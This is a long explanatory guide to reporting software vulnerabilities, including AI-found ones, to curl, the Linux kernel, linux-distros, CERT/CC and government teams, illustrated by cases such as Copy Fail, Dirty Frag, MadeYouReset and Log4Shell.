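This takes about 120 words. The operating system reports a "segmentation fault" when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to. The user has reproduced the crash with the library's own small tool, so the maintainers don't have to install the viewer. If an assistant helps with the wording, it may help most by cutting. Stenberg finds AI-written reports too long, even when the problem is simple, and the curl team wants every report to open with a few sentences written by a person.

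### The load on other projects

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive around nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was getting roughly 70, its team told Infosecurity Magazine. In April, Stenberg asked other projects whether they saw the same trend as curl, and maintainers of more than two dozen said yes, including those of Firefox, Python and Wireshark. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who were receiving many reports were probably the most likely to answer.

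Companies that pay for reports have tightened their terms. GitHub now expects a working proof of concept that shows both exploitability and a concrete security impact, according to Help Net Security. It closes reports in categories it lists as ineligible, which can lower the sender's reputation on HackerOne. These rules apply to flaws in GitHub's own service, not in the projects it hosts. A user who has only a file that causes a crash may not meet the proof-of-concept requirement, and an assistant's safeguards may block the further work needed to meet it.

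Google went further and stopped taking submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* attributes the pause to a sharp rise in invalid and irrelevant reports, many of them apparently AI-generated, and says Google will reassess the programme in early 2027. curl no longer pays for reports, and by October it was receiving few invented ones. Rewards may therefore still attract bad reports, even if better tools explain most of the improvement at curl.

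This also affects genuine reporters. Shubham Shah, a security researcher, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. A week without a reply does not necessarily mean that the maintainers have rejected the report.

### Whether maintainers still owe an answer

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers may no longer owe reporters a reply. In his view, an open-source maintainer may ignore any bug report or suggestion, because feedback is a gift and creates no duty. He used to teach his team that vulnerability reports were the exception. The finder offered a rare insight and kept it confidential long enough for the project to ship a fix, so the project owed the finder a prompt response and public credit.

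He thinks AI has removed both halves of that bargain. Maintainers can run a model on their own code and get much the same findings, and so can attackers, so a finder's silence is worth less. (The PHP2Shell case tests the value of secrecy.) The scarce resource is now the work of deciding which findings are real, and Valsorda thinks a stranger can't help with that. At first he felt that curl's July pause went too far, but he found he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

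The pause somewhat supports Stenberg's position. When it ended, he knew of no serious incident, and no company had bought a support contract to keep its access to the team during July. He admitted it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) nevertheless rejects the advice to disregard AI-assisted reports. A real vulnerability endangers curl's users however someone found it, and the project owes its paying customers secure releases. This doesn't fully answer Valsorda, who wants flaws fixed quickly and doubts only that reading incoming reports is the best way to find them.

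The stronger reply is what happened at curl in September. The team had already searched its code with several AI tools, which led to more than two hundred fixes. Then a researcher at Anthropic privately reported a memory error that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a complete reproducer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, brought its next release forward and published the fix on 14 October, about four weeks after the report. It was only the third vulnerability since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. The researcher had found a flaw that the maintainers' own tools had missed, and had done much of the triage for them.

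The PHP Foundation's guide for maintainers also shows that the duty can be light. Maintainers decide what is in scope and how fast to work, and the Foundation tells them that they don't owe anyone heroic effort. It asks them to acknowledge a report within a few days, even if only with a short note saying that they work on the project in their spare time, because reporters who hear nothing grow frustrated and some eventually publish. A two-line reply takes far less time than the hours of triage that follow, so even an overloaded project can usually send one.

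Valsorda's argument is weakest for someone like the viewer's user. Stenberg has noticed that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has run into. This crash came from a customer's file during ordinary work, and the user should say so in the report, because a maintainer would not learn that by running another scan. If nobody has replied after about two weeks, the user can send one polite reminder, and after that they can take the report to a coordinator.

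## Reporting to the Linux kernel and the closed list for distributions

If the customer's file freezes the whole computer instead of closing the viewer, the fault may be in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and keeps users and programs separate. The Linux kernel's developers have their own rules for security reports, which they tightened in May 2026 after receiving more findings from AI tools than they could handle. Distributions that package the kernel, such as Debian and Ubuntu, share a closed mailing list, linux-distros, whose deadlines conflict with the developers' own. Reporting a flaw to both at once can force it to be made public before a fix exists.

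### What counts as a security bug

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* reserves private reporting for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, threaten many users, and give attackers a capability they should not have on a correctly configured production system. Most reports sent to the kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary bugs, which the developers prefer to handle in public so that more people can test the fix.

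*The Linux Kernel threat model*, a companion document in the kernel documentation, lists what the kernel guarantees. A user without special privileges must not be able to read other users' protected data, change the kernel's configuration or make the machine hang. A freeze that anyone can cause by opening a file therefore looks like a security bug.

The developers exclude many kinds of flaw, though. They do not count a flaw as a vulnerability if the attacker needs administrator rights or physical access, or has to plug in a fake USB device. They also exclude flaws that appear only in experimental drivers or in kernel versions that nobody maintains any more. They treat a problem as an ordinary bug if an administrator could have prevented it by setting proper limits, which could well apply if the customer's file only makes the viewer use up all the memory. The assistant can ask whether the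 freeze happens from an ordinary account with the default settings, and how much memory the viewer was using at the time.

### Writing and addressing the report

Every security report to the kernel needs four items.

| Item | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | An exact version or a commit ID, which identifies one change to the source code. "Latest mainline" is not enough. |
| Description | What goes wrong, with the error traces, and why the fault is in the kernel |
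| Reproducer | A script, source code, list of commands or file-system image that triggers the bug, and a way to confirm that it happened. A program without its source code is not acceptable. |
| Conditions | Any settings, permissions, timing or code changes that the bug depends on |

Many ordinary users will get stuck on the first item. Distributions modify the kernel before they ship it, and the kernel developers do not process reports that give only a distribution's version number. The user would have to reproduce the freeze on a kernel from kernel.org, preferably on a spare or virtual machine. An assistant can explain how, but a user who finds this too difficult should instead report the freeze to their distribution, which supports the kernel they run.

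The developers also hold that a bug nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so is not a security bug. This is too strong, because someone else may be able to reproduce a bug that the reporter could not. It works better as a rule for deciding when a report is ready to send. The developers welcome working exploits but do not require them.

The report goes by email to the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel. A script in the kernel's source code finds them from a file name:

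```
./scripts/get_maintainer.pl --no-l --no-r --pattern-depth 1 fs/example.c
```

The first two options leave out mailing lists and reviewers, and the third limits the search to the most specific match. If the script prints nothing, the file belongs to a wider subsystem, and the user runs the command again without the third option and picks the first names. Writing to the wrong maintainer does little harm, because the kernel developers trust all the maintainers.

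If the message has one or two recipients, the user must copy the security team at security@kernel.org. With a larger group, they should copy the team on their first few reports, or when they resend a message that got no response within a week. Only a reporter who still cannot find the right maintainers should write to the security team alone. The viewer's user may be in this position, since they know which file causes the freeze but not which part of the kernel is at fault. The Linux kernel documentation uses a very similar case as an example of when the security team will help.

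The email should be plain text, preferably without attachments, and cover only one problem. Assistants tend to add Markdown, such as asterisks for bold text, which the user has to remove. The user should also be ready to answer questions and run more tests, since the developers may abandon a report if the sender stops replying.

Apart from the fix, the security team promises never to publish what a reporter sends without the reporter's permission. It cannot sign a confidentiality agreement because it is not a formal body. A separate kernel team assigns CVE identifiers.

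### When AI helped to find the bug

Anyone who used AI to identify a kernel bug must treat the bug as public because, according to the security team, several researchers tend to report such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. The reporter should keep the reproducer private but mention that it exists, so that the maintainers can ask for it.

The kernel developers have also written instructions for AI assistants. The user should have the assistant read both documents first. The assistant must then work on an up-to-date copy of the source code, note the commit ID, check that the bug is real and write a fix. The fix must compile without warnings, pass the kernel's style checker and carry a tag naming the change that introduced the bug. The assistant also runs get_maintainer.pl and writes a plain-text report containing the four items. It adds a temporary section at the top with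 the recipients' addresses and a reminder to check the email program's settings. The user deletes this section before sending the report.

The instructions are slightly inconsistent about where the report should go. One passage is written as if an AI-assisted report will appear on a public list. In the assistant's instructions, however, only the patch (the proposed code change) goes to the list, while the report and reproducer go only to the maintainers. Under a third passage, the reporter shares the reproducer only on request. The closest fit to all three seems to be to post the patch publicly and send the report to the maintainers, leaving out the reproducer until they ask for it.

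The advice just below the AI rule is to report privately when unsure whether a bug is a security bug. That advice is about how serious the bug is, while the AI rule is about how someone found it. If the freeze happened during ordinary work and the assistant only helped to describe it, the AI rule does not apply, and an unsure user should write privately. If the assistant found the flaw by reading source code, the rule does apply, even if the user has reason to think nobody else knows about it.

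It is less clear what to do when the user noticed the freeze and the assistant then traced it to a line of code. A private email is safer here, since the maintainers can still move the discussion to a public list. Willy Tarreau, the kernel developer who wrote the new text, said in *Documentation* in May that the guidance on choosing between public and private reporting was spread over too many sections and that he wanted to rework it. The September version still has this problem.

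### How linux-distros works

The linux-distros list exists to give distributions a few days to prepare updates before a flaw becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules. Openwall is a security project that also develops its own Linux distribution.

In May 2025, Openwall listed members from 21 distributions and vendors, including Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE, Arch Linux, Amazon and Microsoft. A second list adds systems such as FreeBSD. To join, a distribution needs users outside its own organisation and at least a year's record of shipping security fixes within ten days of publication. An existing member, or someone long active on Openwall's public list, must also vouch for the applicant.

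Members may use a report only to fix the flaw for their own users and, in rare, extreme cases, to protect the distribution's most essential servers. They may share it with colleagues who need it for that work, but not with customers or the rest of their company. They may not ship a fix early, even an undocumented one, because an attacker could find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. A member who leaks something must tell the reporter and the list at once, then investigate how far it spread.

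In the first message to the closed list, the reporter must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away, and Openwall prefers less than seven. Other organisations allow much longer, as the PHP2Shell case shows. On the publication date, the reporter must post the details on oss-security, a public mailing list, so that distributions outside the closed list can also fix the flaw. The reporter may hold back an exploit at first, but Openwall suggests publishing it within 30 days. Unlike the kernel's security team, Openwall warns that it may publish everything sent to the closed list once the flaw is public.

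Low-severity flaws and flaws whose fix is already in a public repository should go straight to oss-security. Openwall makes an exception for recent kernel flaws whose fix is already public, because kernel developers often publish a fix without saying that it concerns security.

### Two clocks

The kernel developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready. A reporter or an affected company can ask them to wait up to 7 days for testing and large rollouts, or up to 14 in exceptional cases. That period begins once a fix exists, whereas the linux-distros period begins with the first message to the list, even if there is no fix yet.

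Suppose a reporter writes to both groups on 2 March and the maintainers accept a fix on 20 March. The middle column shows the result, and the last column shows the result if the reporter instead waits for the fix before writing to the list.

| | List told on 2 March | List told on 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Latest publication date under the list's rules | 16 March | 3 April |
| Fix accepted | 20 March | 20 March |
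| Latest release of the fix under the kernel's rules | Immediately, since the flaw is already public | 27 March, or exceptionally 3 April |
| Result | Attackers have the details four days before a fix exists | Distributions can have a week to prepare |

On 26 February 2026, a reporter told linux-distros about several flaws in AppArmor, a kernel security module. Openwall (2026), a record of the year's embargoes, shows the planned disclosure date moving from 3 March to 10 March, and then to whenever the patches reached Torvalds's source tree, even if that slightly exceeded the limit. The details came out on 12 March, after 14.15 days. Three other kernel reports that spring took 17, 20 and almost 50 days to reach oss-security, though the longest delay may be partly because the reporter forgot to post. None of the ten kernel reports that went through the list from June to October took much more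 than a week.

Openwall now requires anyone reporting a kernel flaw to go to the kernel's security team first and write to linux-distros only after the fix. The kernel developers strongly advise the same in a passage that Tarreau (2023) wrote in *Documentation* after the list had relaxed its rules to suit the kernel's way of working. Processor flaws can stay secret for a year, and Solar Designer (2023), who founded Openwall, suggested in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* bringing them to the list only once the publication date is final and about a week away.

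A reporter should therefore write to linux-distros only if they have an accepted fix, a flaw of at least medium severity and a firm date for publication within the next week or so, and are willing to write the public post. The viewer's user meets none of these conditions on the day of the freeze. If the maintainers later confirm a serious flaw and accept a fix, the user can ask them when the fix will be public and then write to the list with the assistant's help. The kernel's security team will not write to the list for them, which mattered a great deal in the next case.

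### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine become root, the account with full control. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with an AI tool, Xint Code, and reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, according to Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*. The developers added a fix to the main source tree on 1 April, and the flaw received its CVE identifier on 22 April, according to a timeline in the blog post *CVE-2026-31431*. Theori published the details and a working exploit on 29 April.

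Nobody had told the linux-distros list about Copy Fail. Few major distributions were shipping the fix when Theori announced the flaw, although the announcement said that most already were. Fedora 42 and later versions had the fix, and the flaw did not affect Ubuntu 26.04. Red Hat, SUSE, Amazon Linux and older Ubuntu releases had advisories but no updates. Debian's security team learned of the flaw from the announcement and released its update the following evening. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported that by 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

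Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, pointed out that the kernel's CVE team had given Copy Fail a severity score. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, checked how useful that score was as a warning and found that the team had scored 168 flaws on the same Saturday. Copy Fail got 7.8, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. He asked the kernel developers to alert linux-distros directly, about a week ahead, when they knew a flaw would attract attention.

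Greg KH (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, refused because the kernel team is not allowed to notify anyone early without notifying everyone. He wrote that government agencies and lawyers had accepted the team's work only on those terms. His standing advice is to install the latest kernel release. He added that nobody was required to tell the CVE team about a coming exploit, so it could not have known that this flaw was urgent. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), he could not remember whether Lee's report had included an exploit, because hundreds or even thousands of other reports had arrived since then.

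Both men have a point. A distribution could not have picked this flaw out of 168 by its score, and the kernel team says it cannot give a private warning. That left Theori to warn the distributions, since it knew when it would publish. The list's exception for kernel flaws would have let it write to the list on 22 April, three weeks after the fix became public, and give the distributions seven days' notice.

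Like Theori, the security company Qualys had decided to skip the list. In March it announced that it would coordinate on kernel flaws only with the kernel's security team. It had found linux-distros clearly useful, but found the two groups' policies too different to work with both. In July, though, a Qualys advisory about the kernel's XFS file system went to linux-distros, and the details came out a week later.

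### Dirty Frag

About a week after Copy Fail became public, Hyunwoo Kim's report of Dirty Frag showed that notice to the distributions can come too late. Dirty Frag is a pair of kernel flaws, one in code for the encrypted network protocol IPsec and the other in code for a networked file system. Neither flaw alone reliably gives an attacker root access, but together they do on most distributions.

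Kim reported the flaws privately on 29 and 30 April and also sent patches to netdev, the public mailing list for the kernel's networking code. The timeline that readers quoted under *Dirtyfrag*, posted by flipped, dates the first patch to 29 April. Kernel developers commonly publish a fix while keeping its security significance and the exploit private.

On 7 May at 15:01 UTC, Kim wrote to linux-distros and proposed a five-day embargo. The forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* quotes the condition that Kim would publish too if someone else published an exploit first. Someone published an exploit for the IPsec flaw that same day. With the distributions' agreement, Kim posted everything on oss-security at 18:59, just under four hours after telling the list.

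Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, Arch Linux and Amazon Linux, among others, had no updates ready. The next morning, Greg KH (2026) reported in *Dirty Frag* that the newest stable kernels fixed the IPsec flaw, but no released kernel fixed the other flaw. Until updates arrived, administrators could block the affected modules, but this could break services that needed them. By 11 May, Microsoft had seen a small number of attacks that may have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

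iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* described the embargo as broken. The person who had published an exploit disagreed. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, explained that it came from the public fix. Another researcher, Brad Spengler, had remarked in public that the change resembled Copy Fail. SiCk read the code, worked out what it repaired and wrote the exploit, without any contact with members of the closed list. SiCk also apologised to Kim. If this account is right, nobody leaked anything, and stricter secrecy on linux-distros would not have helped. The patches had been public for days before the distributions learned why they mattered. Telling the list as soon as the maintainers accepted a fix would have given the distributions more of that time.

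### The argument over AI-found bugs

The AI rule developed over the same days. On 3 May, Tarreau proposed new text to separate security bugs from ordinary ones. In a reply quoted in *Documentation* (Peisach, 2026), Linus Torvalds wanted to go further and make public every security bug that AI finds. He argued that a bug found with fairly standard AI tools is not secret, because others can find it in the same way. He admitted that the state of his inbox might be influencing him.

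Greg KH agreed, mainly because of the many duplicate reports. He also claimed that AI companies feed their models' output back into training, and that outsiders monitor that output anyway. The duplicates are a better argument, because he gave no evidence for these claims and they cannot be true of models that people run on their own computers.

Joshua Peisach objected on 8 May. He wrote that although anyone could always search open-source code for bugs, very few people know about any particular one, and many more people learn of it from a public report. He pointed to Dirty Frag, which had its own website before a complete fix was available, and asked whether the rule could at least be temporary.

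Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied within minutes that the security team had seen about one duplicate report a day during the previous week. He had also asked a model on his own computer to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code, and it found a recently published flaw without a hint. He thought criminals were probably already using such bugs, but that keeping reproducers private would at least slow down unskilled attackers, who in his view do the most damage. He allowed that the rule might change later. Half an hour later he had drafted the AI rule, and the documentation's maintainer accepted the new text on 12 May.

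In late April, Jeremy Stanley had also written on oss-security that he was tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret. Coopersmith replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree.

Tarreau's figures show that more than one person finds some of these bugs, but not how many, because he did not say how many AI-assisted reports arrived without a duplicate. Peisach's objection still holds for reports without a duplicate, and making one public may show attackers where to look. Keeping the reproducer private helps less than it seems to, since SiCk wrote an exploit from the fix alone.

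The final rule is also broader than Torvalds's argument for it. It covers any use of AI to identify a bug, while he was talking about bugs that ordinary AI tools can find and excluded those that need special hardware or a state's resources. Someone who found a serious flaw through weeks of expert work with an unusual tool has a better case for secrecy than someone who asked a chatbot to check a file. They can make that case in a private email to the maintainers and ask how to proceed. This doesn't follow the rule as written, but it doesn't expose anyone, and the maintainers can still tell them to post the bug publicly.

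## One flaw in many vendors' products: CERT/CC and MadeYouReset

Suppose the customer's file also crashes two other document viewers, made by different companies. All three may contain the same faulty library, or each company may have made the same mistake in its own code, and the user can't tell which. CERT/CC takes on cases like this. In 2025 it coordinated the case of MadeYouReset (CVE-2025-8671), a flaw that let an attacker overload many web servers. The case involved more than a hundred vendors.

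### How the attack works

Browsers and servers use the web protocol HTTP/2 to exchange many requests over one connection. Each request has its own stream, and a server limits how many streams a client can have open, for example to 100. Either side can cancel a request by resetting its stream. The stream then no longer counts towards the limit, but many servers keep working on the request. In the Rapid Reset attacks of 2023, attackers sent a batch of requests, cancelled them and immediately sent another batch. Some developers responded by limiting how many resets a client could send. Akamai's *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks* explains how the newer attack gets around that limit. The attacker sends a deliberately invalid message, such as extra data after the end of a request, and the HTTP/2 standard requires the server to reset the stream. The limit doesn't apply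 because the client sent no resets, so abandoned requests pile up until the server runs out of memory or processing power.

The attack bypasses only those defences against Rapid Reset that count the client's resets, although The Hacker News' *New HTTP/2 'MadeYouReset' Vulnerability* (2025) describes the bypass as complete. The developers of the Go programming language had instead capped the number of requests their web server works on at once, which protects it whichever side resets the stream. Each vendor therefore had to test its own server to find out whether it was vulnerable.

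### Twelve weeks of coordination

Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University found the flaw. They reported it directly to the maintainer of hyper, a widely used HTTP library, and to Akamai through its bug bounty programme, while CERT/CC coordinated the wider response. hyper's maintainer, seanmonstar (2025), writes in *hyper HTTP/2 (Didn't) MadeYouReset* that he received the report on 23 May. The earliest vendor statements in CERT/CC's public note, which Cullen wrote, are from 28 May, so CERT/CC's case was probably open by then.

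| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May | The researchers report the flaw to hyper |
| 28 May | Date of the first vendor statements in CERT/CC's note |
| 2 June | Fastly, which delivers websites for other companies, finishes installing its fix |
| 19 June | Varnish Software fixes its paid product, Varnish Enterprise |
| 30 June | hyper releases a precautionary patch |
| 13 August | CERT/CC and the researchers publish. Varnish Software fixes the open-source Varnish Cache |

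CERT/CC's note, last revised in March 2026, lists 119 organisations, 12 as affected, 28 as not affected and 79 as unknown. Of the unknown group, 74 have no dated statement, including Amazon, Apple and Google. The day after publication, Halfacree reported in *'MadeYouReset' HTTP/2 flaw lets attackers DoS servers* that the researchers had coordinated with more than a hundred affected vendors. He was about right on the number but wrong to describe them all as affected.

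Of the 45 organisations with a dated statement, 32 have a date on or before publication day. The number of early replies is probably higher, since some later dates must belong to revised statements. For instance, Red Hat's statement is dated November, but Halfacree had already quoted the company in August.

An "unknown" entry does not mean that the vendor ignored the report. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, is marked as unknown, but Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) write in *MadeYouReset* that the company heard of the flaw in May and confirmed that its systems were not susceptible. F5 and IBM are also marked as unknown, even though two of the seven CVE identifiers in the note are for their products. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular server is safe should also read its vendor's advisory.

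By 14 August, Fastly, Varnish Software and the open-source web server project Apache Tomcat had announced fixes. Mozilla was still waiting for patches to other vendors' software that many of its websites ran on. The Zephyr Project, which makes an operating system for small devices, had told CERT/CC in May that it was probably affected and was investigating.

The vendors also disagreed about how much the flaw mattered. Tomcat's developers rated it important, while Varnish Software rated it low. The Node.js team did not consider it a vulnerability. seanmonstar saw only higher processor use in hyper and decided against a CVE identifier. The researchers then sent a second reproducer that crashed some servers built on his library, but he blamed the servers' own code and did not change his decision. The working group responsible for the HTTP standard said the protocol itself had no flaw. CERT/CC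 published many of these statements next to its own description of the flaw. Its policy is to publish vendors' statements even when they disagree with it, so a reporter who goes through CERT/CC should expect any vendor's objections to be published too.

### What the reporter sees

The user reports a vulnerability to CERT/CC through its online Vulnerability Reporting Form. CERT/CC strongly recommends first logging in to VINCE, the website where it runs its cases. After submitting the form, the user receives an email with a reference number, the VRF number, which confirms only that the report has arrived. The report stays marked "Pending" while the coordinators decide whether to take the case. The user can add comments and files during this time. If the coordinators have a question, they post it under the report and VINCE emails the user about the update, but the user has to log in to read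 it.

CERT/CC warns that it may delay or reject a report that contains too little information. It also asks about any deadlines, such as a planned conference talk. For the three viewers, the report should name the companies the user has already written to and give the dates.

If CERT/CC accepts the report, it opens a case in VINCE and normally adds the reporter. The coordinators, the reporter and the vendors share one discussion and one set of documents. The reporter can write privately to the coordinators but cannot use the VINCE inbox to write to a vendor. Competing companies may all download the reproducer, which is another reason to remove the customer's text from it first. CERT/CC gives the vendors the reporter's name and contact details unless the reporter asks it not to, so the assistant should mention this before the user submits the form.

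Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the flaw becomes public 45 days after the initial report, about three times the linux-distros limit, whether or not a fix exists. In its guide for reporters, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, which could make the date slightly later. CERT/CC will usually publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It will wait longer if the repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system, and it can negotiate another date with the vendors or the reporter.

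Counting from 28 May, CERT/CC's default 45 days would have ended on 12 July, about a month before it published its note on MadeYouReset. The note gives no reason for the delay. The exception for changes to a standard doesn't fit well with what the HTTP working group had said, so a negotiated date seems more likely.

One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC usually sends the vendors and the reporter a draft of its public notice, called a Vulnerability Note, for comment. The user should check that the draft describes the crash correctly and credits them as they wish.

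As of June 2026, CERT/CC's policy had no separate rule for reports prepared with AI, unlike the Linux kernel's policy. CERT/CC tries to verify a report before accepting it, so a user who relied on an assistant should state which results they reproduced themselves. The assistant should check the current policy before quoting a deadline from it.

### When to involve CERT/CC

If only one viewer crashes and its vendor answers, the user gains little from a coordinator, because the vendor can test the file and fix the program itself. The same is true if the user knows that the fault is in a library such as libcurl, because curl's maintainers can fix the library for every product that includes it.

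A coordinator can reach silent vendors and warn many vendors at once. It can also help a reporter who does not know which vendors a flaw affects, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The three crashing viewers are an example. CERT/CC also helps people who are new to disclosure, and it may be able to test a flaw independently if a vendor and a reporter disagree about whether it is real or serious.

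A vendor that replied once and then went quiet is harder to judge than one that has never answered. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* counts such a vendor as non-responsive only after at least two weeks of silence despite repeated messages, and once an agreed publication date has passed. If the two sides never agreed on a date, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last response. This protects a company whose security staff are busy or on holiday, and a user with an unexplained crash can usually wait that long.

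A user who reports through CERT/CC can also write to a vendor directly, as the MadeYouReset researchers did with hyper. This worked well, and seanmonstar praised them for explaining the attack, supplying a script he could test with, and staying respectful throughout. The user should tell CERT/CC about any direct report, so that the user and CERT/CC don't agree on different publication dates with the same vendor.

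### If CERT/CC declines

CERT/CC may turn down a correct report because the severity is low, because it lacks staff time, or because it doesn't think it could add much. The last reason could easily apply to a crash in a single viewer whose vendor answers email.

The next step is to report directly to each vendor the user can identify. For the three viewers, that means three separate messages, each with the same file and a note that other products crash too. A national response team may also help, as the Log4Shell case shows. If a vendor reviews the report and refuses to act, CERT/CC considers the reporter's implied obligation to that vendor over, and the reporter may publish. If a vendor has merely stopped answering, CERT/CC suggests sending it a copy of the planned publication a few days ahead. Before publishing anything about a shared flaw, though, the user should consider the other two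 companies, which may be working on a fix.

The user may also stop. CERT/CC has found that many vendors are happy to receive a report even if the reporter disappears right after sending it. Three emails with a small file attached are already a useful contribution from someone who only wanted to open a customer's document.

### How many vendors to tell

A vendor told of a flaw early can prepare a fix, but it can also leak the details. CERT/CC warns that the risk of a leak grows dramatically as more parties join, and advises reporters and vendors to consider a shorter embargo in large cases. A rough model assumes that each recipient has a chance q of leaking in any given week, independently of the others. The chance that n recipients keep the secret for t weeks is then (1 − q)^(nt), which falls as n or t grows. The table uses q = 0.001, chosen only for illustration.

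| Recipients | Still secret after 4 weeks | Still secret after 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 90% |
| 100 | 67% | 33% |

Real vendors differ greatly in how careful they are, and a leak may go unnoticed. But the formula multiplies the number of recipients by the number of weeks, so a coordinator who adds many vendors can keep the overall risk down by publishing sooner.

The MadeYouReset embargo had more than a hundred recipients and lasted at least 11 weeks, and Akamai wrote after publication that nobody had observed an attack using the flaw. This is encouraging, but one case can't show that such long and wide embargoes are safe, and many large vendors already had working defences, which made the secret less valuable to an attacker. The case also shows that a coordinator has to tell many vendors who turn out to have nothing to fix, since only testing could separate the 28 unaffected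 organisations from the 12 affected ones.

CERT/CC's policy also allows it to inform others before publication, including outside experts, its sponsors, operators of critical infrastructure and vendors whose products are not vulnerable. A user who worries about secrecy can ask the coordinators who else will receive the report.

A fix can also reveal the flaw, as with Dirty Frag. hyper's patch was public for more than six weeks before the embargo ended. seanmonstar thought this acceptable because the harm was slight and the patch completed a defence that was already public, and he wrote it as a general code cleanup. Varnish Software gave its paying customers a fix eight weeks before users of the open-source version, who were exposed if anyone worked out what had changed. linux-distros forbids such early fixes, but a coordinator dealing with a hundred independent companies would find that rule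 much harder to enforce.

A year later, the security company Calif told fewer vendors and published much sooner. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* describes another flaw, found by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that lets an attacker exhaust a web server's memory. Calif told the developers of the web server nginx in April 2026, who released a fix the next day. It told Apache's developers on 27 May, and they had a fix in their public code the same day. Calif then used AI to check other servers, found that Microsoft's, Envoy's and Cloudflare's software was vulnerable too, and notified their maintainers. It published at the start of June, when none of the three had a patch. Envoy released one by 3 June.

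A commenter on the post, writing in defence of Envoy's users, called the disclosure irresponsible and said Calif should have used VINCE to reach every maker of HTTP/2 software. Calif replied that the fixes were already public and that anyone watching them could use AI to work out the attack, so keeping quiet would have done more harm than good. It also admitted that it had more or less forgotten about the flaw after writing to nginx.

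Calif's argument is reasonable for late May, but by then the best time to tell the other vendors had passed. If Calif had tested other servers in April, before nginx's fix came out, CERT/CC could have warned their developers while the flaw was still secret. nginx might still have released its fix the next day, since CERT/CC treats an embargo as a courtesy to vendors and can't force them to wait. A user whose file crashes three viewers should therefore tell CERT/CC about all three in the first report, before any vendor publishes a fix.

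## Government response teams: Log4Shell and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Most countries have an official computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which may help the viewer's user if the vendor doesn't respond and CERT/CC declines the case. Some governments also require companies to report flaws to them, and a government that learns of an unfixed flaw could use it for spying. Log4Shell, a flaw that an engineer in China reported in 2021, drew public attention to this concern.

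### Log4Shell and Alibaba Cloud

Log4j is a free library from the Apache Software Foundation that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. The versions then in use replaced certain expressions in the recorded text with information from elsewhere, including other computers. An attacker could type such an expression into a login box, and when the program recorded the attempt, Log4j would fetch the attacker's code from the internet and run it. This flaw, CVE-2021-44228, became known as Log4Shell.

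Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported Log4Shell to Apache on 24 November 2021. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology heard of it from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. That was 15 days after Apache was told, and about when the rest of the world found out. On 22 December, Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) reported that regulators had suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company, which they accused of failing to report and address the flaw promptly. The suspension was for six months, and the South China Morning Post reported that the ministry would then reconsider the partnership.

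Alibaba Cloud probably had not broken the law. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned at the time, explained that new rules required Chinese companies to report vulnerabilities in their own software, and Log4j was Apache's. The penalty is consistent with this, since the ministry withdrew a partnership and the news reports mention no fine. Alibaba Cloud did not argue this, though. It said it had not realised at first how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information in time.

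Chen had followed coordinated disclosure by telling the upstream project first. Apache had about two weeks to work on a fix before the details spread. Telling the ministry on the same day would not have harmed Apache if the ministry had kept the vulnerability secret and not exploited it, but critics of China's rules doubt that it would have done both.

### What China's rules require

The rules had been in effect for less than three months when Chen wrote to Apache. Three authorities issued them on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). They require companies that provide network products to fix vulnerabilities promptly and help their users take precautions.

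They must also pass what they learn to the ministry within two days, according to The Record's article-by-article summary. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* quotes Article 5, which requires product providers, network operators and platforms that collect vulnerabilities to keep a channel open for reports and store records of those reports for at least six months. It also quotes Article 6, which only "encourages" other organisations and individuals.

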